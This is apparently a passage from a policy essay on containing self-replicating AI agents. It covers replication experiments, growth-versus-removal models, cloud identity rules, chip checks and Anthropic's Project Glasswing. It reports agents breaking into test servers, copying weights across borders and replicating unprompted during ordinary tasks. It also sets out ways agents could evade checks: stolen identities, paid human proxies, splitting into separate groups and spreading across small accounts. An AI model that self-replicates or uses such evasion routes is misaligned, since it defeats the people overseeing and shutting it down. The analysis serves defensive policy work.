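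*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the copying step by itself on thirty models from eight families. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the experimenters had given it access to the target machine.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of them at Palisade Research, tested whether AI agents could break into a test server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions, all in one task. The hosted models couldn't copy their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI hold, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

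| Model running the agent | Weights it had to copy | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

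These figures leave out the runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a copy in only 7% of all runs. But anyone who holds its weights can remove the refusals.

The copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers then stopped it. In a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, against different targets. The population grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. That takes about three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33% and about 17 at 6%.

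The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw, no defences and a stored password that opened the whole machine, and the agents knew where to find it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very easy to notice. Air and colleagues agree that real servers are better defended. They expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right processors, but they did not test this.

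On 12 October, Anthropic published newer results from simplified tests with some security steps removed. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Models with under 30 billion weights could do parts of it but struggled to finish. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, anthropic warns* adds a forecast that small models might be only months from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Anthropic's tests, like Palisade's, were easier than the real world, but both groups have now seen complete replication by models that anyone can download.

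By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without instructions. However, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running under heavy load, and over half the models they tested tried to replicate. The agents had legitimate access to a cluster of computers, and starting another copy is a normal way to handle more load, so the result is better evidence of misplaced initiative than of a wish to escape. A criminal doesn't need an agent to have either, because the criminal can tell it to spread.

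### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

People who worry about runaway AI often imagine a system far more intelligent than any human. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. His estimate of their number rests on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take $10^{14}$ a second:

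$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The computing that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky assumed for this estimate that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Either input could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which would change the result by the same factor.

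In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives a lower figure for an earlier date. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model around 2027 could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed could do as much desk work as ten million people, at least when they don't have to wait for the physical world or slower software.

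Neither estimate forecasts how many copies would be out of control, because the developer owns the computers and can switch them off, as OpenAI eventually did with the agents behind the July attack. Karnofsky answers that the copies could persuade, trick or threaten people into renting servers for them, so that on paper the servers would belong to ordinary customers. This would also give police human accomplices to find. He deliberately leaves aside why the copies would turn against people. Copies of a single model are more likely to share a goal than systems from rival developers, but police could still benefit if the copies had different instructions and got in one another's way.

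### When growth outruns removal

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the size of the population matters so much. Suppose the copies double every 30 days when nobody interferes. The daily growth rate is then

$$g = \frac{\ln 2}{30} = 0.0231$$

or about 2.3%. Suppose also that police can find and remove at most $K = 100$ copies a day. The number of copies, $N$, changes each day by roughly

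$$\frac{dN}{dt} = gN - K$$

The population shrinks only while $K$ is larger than $gN$, so $N$ must be below $K/g$, or about 4,300. Above that number, the population grows even though police remove 100 copies every day.

Small differences in the number of copies when police begin have large effects. If there are 4,000, police can clear them all in about 112 days, but this takes some 11,200 removals because new copies keep appearing. If there are 5,000, removing copies at the same rate leaves about 9,700 after 90 days and 47,000 after 180. Police can clear 1,000 copies in only 11 or 12 days, but if they wait, those copies pass the threshold in about nine weeks.

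The threshold depends equally on police capacity and on the doubling time:

| Copies removed per day | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 430 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 4,300 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 43,000 | 130,000 |

Hiring ten times as many investigators raises the threshold tenfold. A population that doubles every 30 days grows tenfold in about 100 days, and one that doubles every 10 days does so in about 33, so the extra staff give police less additional time when the copies spread faster.

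Nobody knows the real doubling time. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, but that doesn't mean a population would double every hour, because an agent would first have to find a suitable machine and most attempts might fail. Growth would also slow as the agents ran out of machines. Suppose that there are only $C$ computers they could ever use, and that growth slows in proportion as these fill up:

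$$\frac{dN}{dt} = gN\left(1-\frac{N}{C}\right) - K$$

The population then grows fastest when copies occupy half of the computers, adding $gC/4$ copies a day. Police who can remove 100 a day stay ahead at every population size if $C$ is below about 17,300, so keeping agents off suitable computers can matter as much as removing the copies already running. If models learn to run on television boxes, $C$ could rise into the millions, and the limit would no longer help.

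Police could also remove many copies at once. Suppose half the copies share a recognisable feature, or signature, and discovering it lets an automated tool remove that half. This sets the population back by one doubling, or 30 days. If there are 8,000 copies, one discovery reduces them to 4,000, and ordinary removal can then remove the rest. With a million copies, police need eight such discoveries in quick succession to get below the threshold.

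A steady supply of discoveries would be better still. If police find a new signature every 30 days and each one removes half of the remaining copies, they cancel the growth, and ordinary removals then shrink the population whatever its size. A signature removes more copies when the population is larger, whereas a detective who handles one case at a time always removes the same number.

But police can use each signature only once, because the surviving copies are those that didn't have it, and their descendants may not have it either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the others over time. This requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on, such as their instructions, settings or further training. If they are exact duplicates, police could remove nearly all of them with one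 signature.

### Enforcement swamping

Police face a similar threshold with human offenders. When offences increase and the number of officers doesn't, each offender runs a smaller risk of punishment, so offending becomes more attractive. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) calls this enforcement swamping.

His example is a car park with 1,000 commuters. Parking legally costs $10, a ticket for parking illegally costs $30, and the only attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a 10% chance of a ticket and expects to lose $3, so nobody has a reason to pay. If $N$ drivers park illegally, the expected fine is

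$$30 \times \frac{100}{N}$$

This equals the $10 cost of parking legally when $N$ is 300. With fewer than 300 offenders, breaking the rule costs more than obeying it, so the remaining offenders should start parking legally. With more than 300, breaking it costs less, so other drivers should start breaking it too. The same drivers, fines and attendant can therefore produce a car park where almost everyone obeys or one where almost nobody does.

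Each AI copy's risk of removal falls in the same way. If police remove 100 copies a day, a copy's daily risk is 2.3% when there are 4,300 copies and 0.23% when there are 43,000. At the threshold, this risk equals the daily growth rate, so police remove copies as fast as new ones appear.

The growth has a different cause, however. Kleiman's commuters decide to offend because they notice that the risk has fallen, so changing their beliefs can reverse the process. A population of AI copies can grow without any copy knowing the risk. Police can still influence the people who start such populations. If many operators release self-copying agents, each operator is less likely to be caught, and others may conclude that they can do the same.

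Kleiman's remedy is to concentrate enforcement. The attendant announces that he will ticket the front of the car park first, where he has time to catch everyone. Drivers there start parking legally, so he can move further back, and eventually he covers the whole car park without writing more tickets per day. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives a version with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both offend, each expects to lose only $7.50, so neither obeys. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too, and nobody pays a penalty.

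This could work on human operators. If police announced that they would put all their effort into agents that attack hospitals, an operator who believed them would have a reason to keep an agent away from hospitals. It would not work on copies that ignore threats. Police could still concentrate their removals by clearing every copy from one hosting company before moving to the next. In the car park, the front rows stay clear after the attendant moves on because drivers expect a ticket. Copies that ignore threats would not be deterred in this way, so the cleared company has to keep new ones out or it will fill up again.

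Kleiman also notes that coordinated offenders can overwhelm a system that has been working well. If all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, a single attendant could ticket only a tenth of them. He considers this unlikely because offenders seldom meet to plan together. AI agents can coordinate more easily, and those in the July attack exchanged tens of thousands of messages. A population could grow quietly and then offend all at once, when the police were unprepared for so many cases.

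### What favours the police

Copies of one model share its weaknesses. If investigators can identify one copy by a certain file name, traffic pattern or programming error, the same clue may reveal thousands. By contrast, learning to recognise one member of a human gang does little to help police recognise the others. Investigators with the necessary hardware can also run a captured copy on an isolated computer and study how it behaves as many times as they like.

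The copies need hardware that is still fairly scarce. Palisade's larger model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre processors, and Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers connected to the internet have suitable ones. Moving that much data and running the processors hard produce signs that a network's owner can look for. These signs are less useful in companies that work with AI, where people move large models every day.

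Self-copying agents also need money, unless they run entirely on stolen computing. They must pay for rented computing every hour, so a bank that freezes an account could stop all the copies that depend on it. The agents' victims may also report the thefts. An offender who needs only a laptop is much harder to cut off from resources.

Police can automate removal too. The Dutch clean-up of infected websites during Operation Endgame would have taken far longer if officers had treated each website as a separate case. But software working quickly to delete running models could delete a hospital's legitimate system by mistake. Police also need legal authority to change somebody else's computer, which they may not have abroad. Measures that would affect the whole internet raise these problems on a far larger scale.

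### What favours the offender

An AI system can replace lost copies of itself without recruiting anyone. People have brought some booters back within a day of a takedown, so an AI that can install a new copy in an hour could return even faster if it had a machine ready.

Detection is slow by comparison. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which found that organisations typically took 10 days to notice an intruder. If a population of AI copies doubled every 10 days, it would have doubled by the time a typical victim noticed the first break-in. Automated alarms can shorten the delay, but the Hugging Face case showed that they help only if somebody responds.

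National borders slow police more than they slow the copies. In the Palisade demonstration, the copies crossed three borders in under three hours. If the servers used had belonged to real victims, investigators would have needed help in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Requests for evidence from abroad can take months, and by then the copies may have moved again. Each court or company controls only its own part of the population, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that in an open environment no party can enforce a shutdown of the whole.

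The weights are the hardest thing to remove. An unused file on a disk generates no network traffic and needs no processor, so police can't detect it the way they detect a running agent. In some of Palisade's tests, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. Deleting every running copy of an open-weight model would therefore leave the weights available to download. In the 30-day example, a single surviving copy would take about a year to reach 4,300 again. Police could use that year to repair vulnerable machines and prepare, but they would have to keep looking for copies.

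### Prison for a person, deletion for a copy

Kleiman reports that the number of people in American prisons and jails rose from about 300,000 in the mid-1970s to more than two million by 2005. He accepts that this reduced crime, partly through incapacitation, but considers the reduction small for such a large increase. Even so, each prison sentence removes a particular person, along with the skills and contacts they have built up.

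Imprisoning a gang's only safe-breaker can end its burglaries, but deleting one copy of an AI system is much less disruptive because the other copies have the same skills. If the copies share notes, the others may also have its plans, passwords and list of victims. A copy can do something the others can't only if its operator has given it information they lack.

The effect of deleting a copy depends on whether the population still has room to grow. If there are plenty of computers left to spread to, deleting a copy early also prevents its descendants. In the 30-day example, one copy fewer today means eight fewer in 90 days. If the copies have already filled every computer they can reach, another soon replaces the deleted one, much as a new dealer takes over a street corner after police arrest the previous one. To keep copies off that computer, police have to take it away or repair the flaw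 that let the deleted copy in.

The closest equivalent to imprisoning an AI system would be to stop every running copy and secure every file that could be used to start another. A developer can do this while it holds the only weights, though even then OpenAI needed ten days to find the last version of its research model on its own systems. Once the weights are published, this is practically impossible, so police would have to settle for keeping the number of harmful copies low, as they do with burglaries.

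## Identity checks on cloud customers: policing through computing providers

A harmful copy of a model has to run on a computer, and many operators rent theirs. The company that owns a rented computer can switch it off without help from the model's developer or the operator, and it usually has some record of who is paying. Infrastructure is therefore the only one of the three levels of regulation where rules still work after somebody has altered the weights.

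A computing provider can help the police without reading a customer's prompts. It can record who rented which processors, when and how they paid, and it can shut down all of that customer's machines at once. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who argue that such companies could keep records, verify claims and enforce rules for advanced AI. All of this is much less useful if the customer gave a false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to make it harder for customers to do so.

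### What the 2024 proposal required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered American companies that rent out computing on which customers can run software of their choice. It explains that foreign attackers rent American servers, abandon them after an attack and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may not know who their customers are.

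Each company would have had to collect every new customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and internet addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer company or owned at least 25% of it. Companies could have chosen their own methods, as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would also have had to decide in advance when to refuse or close an account they could not verify. They would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, giving police time to request them. Foreign resellers would have had to make the same checks, and an American company that learned a reseller had not done so would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

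Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would not have had to report a customer who only ran a model, such as a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, although the identity check would still have applied. The broad definition of training might have included retraining K3 to remove its refusals, but a provider would have had to report this only if it knew about it.

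The legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Donald Trump ordered the identity checks in the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), on the last full day of his first term. Joe Biden added the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers in a second order in 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the emergency for another year in March and lists the 2021 order among the measures still in force.

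Commerce could therefore still finalize the identity-check requirement, but it would probably need a new legal basis for the training reports. It does not seem to have finalized either. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), entries in two databases that track American rules, list no final version. However, the AGORA entry relies on a copy from March 2025, and the FR Tracker entry is undated.

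The proposal's largest gap also comes from the emergency law. Because that law concerns foreign threats, a provider would have asked American customers for their names without having to verify them. A foreign gang could therefore have posed as an American customer.

### The export rule of November 2026

A newer American rule works through the supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre has needed a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if their owner starts renting them to such companies. Suppliers have to ask what the data centre knows about its customers. According to Katten's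 *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier that gets no answer will be presumed to know of a forbidden use.

This is a form of identity check, and unlike the 2024 proposal it extends to foreign providers. But its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from going to third countries to rent chips they can't buy. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 processors. Cambodia is on Katten's list of restricted countries, so the rule could in principle cover a company that fronted for the Poipet scam network, though a scam network would have little use for that many processors.

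The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant this power.

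Other governments have taken different approaches. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, but Ansari notes that this counts the computing used to train a model but not to run it. China has required users of many internet services to give their real names since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and its large cloud companies ask customers for identity documents. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. The government would then know where the processors are but not who rents them.

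### How much computing a model needs

Whether an offender has to rent at all depends mainly on the size of the model. A model with $N$ weights (also called parameters), each stored in $b$ bits, takes up

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

because a byte has eight bits. For a model with 3 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, this gives

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1.5\ \text{TB}$$

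Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 1,500 gigabytes of weights need at least 11 of these processors. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Since data-centre machines commonly hold eight processors, an operator would probably rent two machines. Kimi K3 has slightly fewer parameters than this example, but its download is 1.56 terabytes, so it needs at least 12 processors.

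| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits each | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | One data-centre processor, or a desktop computer with unusually large memory |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | At least 11 data-centre processors with 141 GB each |

The 11 processors are the minimum needed to hold all the weights in fast memory. An operator who accepts slow answers could keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper. But few people have a suitable machine at home, so most who want to run a model of this size will have to rent one or buy hardware so expensive that the seller would probably remember the sale.

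Identity checks on cloud customers don't affect someone who runs a model on their own computer, and models small enough for that can already do harm. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, broke into test servers and copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs. Gomes mentions free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on consumer hardware, though compressing Qwen's weights to 4 bits might make it somewhat less capable. He also cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If costs keep falling, an offender will be able to do on a desktop what now takes rented machines, so checks on rented computing can delay the spread of a given ability but not prevent it.

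The November rule has the opposite problem, because it applies only to very large customers. A company could run 68 copies of the 3-trillion-parameter model on 750 processors without reaching the threshold. The 2024 identity checks had no minimum, so they would have covered a foreigner who rented a single processor.

### Whom the checks would reach

The table applies the 2024 proposal to the kinds of operator in the earlier cases, as if Commerce had put it into force.

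| Operator | What the identity check would achieve |
|---|---|
| Careless foreign company renting under its own name | Police learn whom to contact, and the provider can stop the machines |
| Foreign gang with forged or stolen documents | It may pass, but the provider can still connect its payments and machines |
| American, or a gang posing as one | The provider records a name and does not have to verify it |
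| Customer who buys a model's answers from an inference provider | Probably none, because the customer does not run their own software |
| Owner of a private machine | None |
| Agent on hacked computers | None, since any record names the victim |

The inference providers may matter most in practice, because a scammer who buys K3's answers from one of them doesn't need to rent processors. The proposal would have required cloud providers to verify foreign inference providers that rented their processors, but not the people who sent those companies requests. Ansari explains why checking those people is harder than checking customers who train models. A customer who trains a large model makes a big, long-term commitment, whereas a company that serves a model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from software.

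An agent that rents its own computers would have to get past the check too. It could use a stolen identity or pay a person to open the account. The police could question and charge that person, unlike the agent.

### What similar checks by banks have achieved

Banks have done this kind of policing for decades. They verify new customers, watch for suspicious payments and report these to the authorities, or risk large fines. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) points out that the cloud proposal borrowed its identity programme from banking. The proposal did not require cloud companies to report suspicious customers, though Commerce asked for comments on whether it should.

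The results in banking are discouraging if the aim is to take criminals' money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of such money, probably around 0.2%. Europol calculated in 2016 that European authorities froze or seized about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated about 1.1%. These percentages rest on rough guesses about the total, but the share seized would still be small unless those guesses were many times too high.

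*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) tested identity checks more directly. The researchers posed as consultants seeking to set up an anonymous company and emailed more than 3,700 firms selling this service across 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not request proper identification, including 22% that requested none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Rules against anonymous companies already existed, so the experiment shows that a rule may achieve little if nobody tests whether firms follow it. A government could run the same test on cloud companies at low cost.

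Seizures also understate what banks contribute. Detectives use bank records to connect suspects and prove who received the money, even when the money is gone. Some people may never attempt a fraud because they can't open an account, and they don't appear in any statistics. For AI, too, the records might be the main benefit. Anthropic connected fraudulent accounts partly through shared payment methods, and a cloud company could look for the same connection among customers who rent processors.

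Computing is easier to guard than money in one respect. Almost every criminal who makes a profit has to move it, and the transfers look like any others to a bank. Fewer criminals need a large block of processors, which are physical machines that a provider can switch off. But a bank can freeze a criminal's earnings, while a cloud company that closes an account only cuts off access to its own computers, so the operator keeps the model's weights and can try another provider.

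### Could the checks stop an agent from paying for computing?

AI safety researchers have publicly debated how well such controls would work against AI agents that run without a human operator. One view is that police would struggle to stop the agents' crimes but could fairly easily stop them from spending the proceeds on computing. To rent processors, an agent has to deal with a company that can refuse. The more copies it runs, the more traces they leave, and the easier they are to find and shut down.

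Others doubt this because many processors are untracked, in gaming computers as well as in data centres. Agents could pay people to buy processors in shops, have them delivered through intermediaries or set up fake AI start-ups to order them. Some countries might keep their rules lax to attract business. The agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of groups with separate accounts and security, so finding one group would reveal little about the rest. One participant in the debate said he had rented three machines, each with eight H100s, the week before without an identity check.

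That anecdote shows that some companies were checking very little, but it isn't evidence about how well a check would work. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The doubters accept that governments could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's processors, and they don't expect the agents to have as much computing power as a large company. They deny only that governments could shut down every copy, and the other side doesn't need to claim that governments could. Keeping the number of agents small would still be valuable, because police could then remove them faster than they spread.

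The agents' ways around the checks also have drawbacks. Any human buyer, landlord or company director they use could talk to the police or keep the money. Splitting into separate groups prevents a single discovery from exposing all the agents, but each group must then find its own computers. These drawbacks are smaller for a human gang that already has such helpers.

### Small accounts and foreign providers

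An operator could also avoid attention by renting one processor from each of a dozen companies and spreading the model across them. Each machine would hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. If the machines have to pass on 32 kilobytes for each fragment of a word, a connection that carries one gigabyte a second could handle about 30,000 fragments a second, enough for many conversations at once. The delay between distant machines is more of a problem. If each of the 11 transfers takes 20 milliseconds, every new fragment takes at least 0.22 seconds, so a single conversation gets fewer than five a second. That is tolerable for a scam letter but slow for an agent that writes thousands of words before it acts.

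American banks report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals use the same trick and make several smaller deposits. Congress responded by making it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. A law on computing could ban splitting in the same way, and the November rule already adds up the capacity of linked data centres. But companies would have to compare customer records to notice that a dozen small accounts belong together, which creates a new privacy problem.

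Foreign providers were a weak point of the 2024 proposal, which did not cover even the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Some companies warned that the threat of restrictions would drive customers abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that under the November rule, suppliers may need to find out about their customers' customers, which makes it harder to hide behind resellers. The US can demand this because many data centres depend on American chip technology, but it would lose some of that influence if Chinese chips became a good substitute.

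An international agreement would not need every country at first. Gomes cites a 2024 study which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and that 30 of those offered the processors AI needs. China and the United States together had nearly half of these regions. An agreement among 30 governments would be easier to reach than one among 190. However, the study did not count private data centres or small rental companies, and one country that refused to join could attract the worst customers.

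### Checks built into the chips

Private machines have no provider to check the customer, so some researchers want the chip itself to enforce rules. Location verification is the simplest version. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip can be at most

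$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A chip that replies this fast to a server in Singapore can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key.

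This technique is close to practical use. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software to estimate where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export, in order to catch smugglers. The checks would be less useful to police looking for a rogue AI, who could know that a chip is in Singapore without knowing who is using it or which model it is running.

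Attestation could provide more information. The chip signs a description of the software loaded on it, and an outsider compares this description with an approved list. Recent data-centre processors can already do this so that customers can verify that a cloud company has not tampered with their programs. But the check is optional, and an operator with something to hide would not ask for it. Policing such an operator would require a chip that slows down or stops unless it receives approval.

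Gomes supports research in this direction, including work on a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). He suggests that chips could log training runs and limit how much computing an unapproved program may use. FlexHEG is still only a proposal, and Gomes names older chips, large-scale deployment and civil liberties as problems. Processors that people already own would keep working without it for years. Someone who has a chip at home also has unlimited time to attack its defences. Whoever controlled the approvals could switch off a hospital's or newspaper's computers, so someone who stole that authority might do more damage than the offenders it was meant to stop.

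### Privacy and cost

The checks would collect information about all cloud customers, most of whom are honest. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, supports the aim of the 2024 proposal but objects to much of its method. Americans would have to prove their nationality, and providers would store payment details and a log of each foreign customer's visits, which the group thinks may break European privacy law. Its strongest objection is to the training reports, because the US Stored Communications Act forbids providers to hand over some of the information in them without a subpoena or other legal process.

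Commerce had made some concessions, dropping the idea of collecting national identity numbers and limiting which employees could see the records. The objection to the training reports is also less urgent because Trump revoked the order behind them. The remaining requirements could respect the Stored Communications Act if the provider kept the identity records and gave them to police only in response to a legal demand, as phone companies do. Stored records would still attract thieves, and a journalist or dissident abroad might reasonably fear any record of their name.

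Commerce estimated that the whole proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know whether 25 or 1,837 companies would have to comply. It expected checking each new account to take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39, and it assumed that no company would open more than 1,000 covered accounts a year. A large cloud company might open many more, and at 100,000 a year the checks would cost it $3.9 million.

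A $39 check is trivial for a customer renting 11 processors for tens of thousands of dollars a month, but it would use up almost eight months' revenue from a student who pays $5 a month for a small server. Governments could therefore require full verification only above a certain amount of computing, well below the 750 processors of the November rule. A threshold of eight, for instance, would exempt the student and most small businesses but cover anyone who rented enough to run K3 in one place. It would miss people running small models, but they can already avoid the checks by using a computer at home.

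## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders strong AI first

Potential victims of an AI system that breaks into computers can repair flaws in their own systems beforehand. This helps even when the AI runs on a private computer, where identity checks on cloud customers have no effect. Repairing a flaw stops every copy of the AI that relies on that flaw, even if the authorities don't know the copy exists or nobody behind it fears punishment.

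Anthropic tried this on a large scale in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, including some who would take fewer precautions. It therefore kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws in their software first.

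### Who got the model and what they found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the access programme, names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the operating system that most of the world's servers use. More than 40 other organisations got access to search for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that make open-source software safer.

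The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of a machine. The programs' maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

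By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. One partner bank also used Claude Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

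About 150 more organisations joined in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In August the company began offering the next version, Mythos 5, through security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of these products receive a result, such as a suggested repair, but can't send prompts to the model, so a dishonest customer has much less chance of getting the model to write an attack. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of more direct access.

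### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Most of the flaws that Claude models found in open-source software are still there. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models report a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms check it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
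| Maintainers issue a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14%. The two percentages cover different sets of flaws, but there is no sign in them that repairs are catching up.

People do most of the slow work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive large numbers of worthless reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. Companies that repair their own code are faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that at the time used a publicly available Claude model, fixed over 2,100 flaws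 in three weeks.

Outsiders have also questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's records with one another after almost five months. The dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, still considers AI very useful for finding them.

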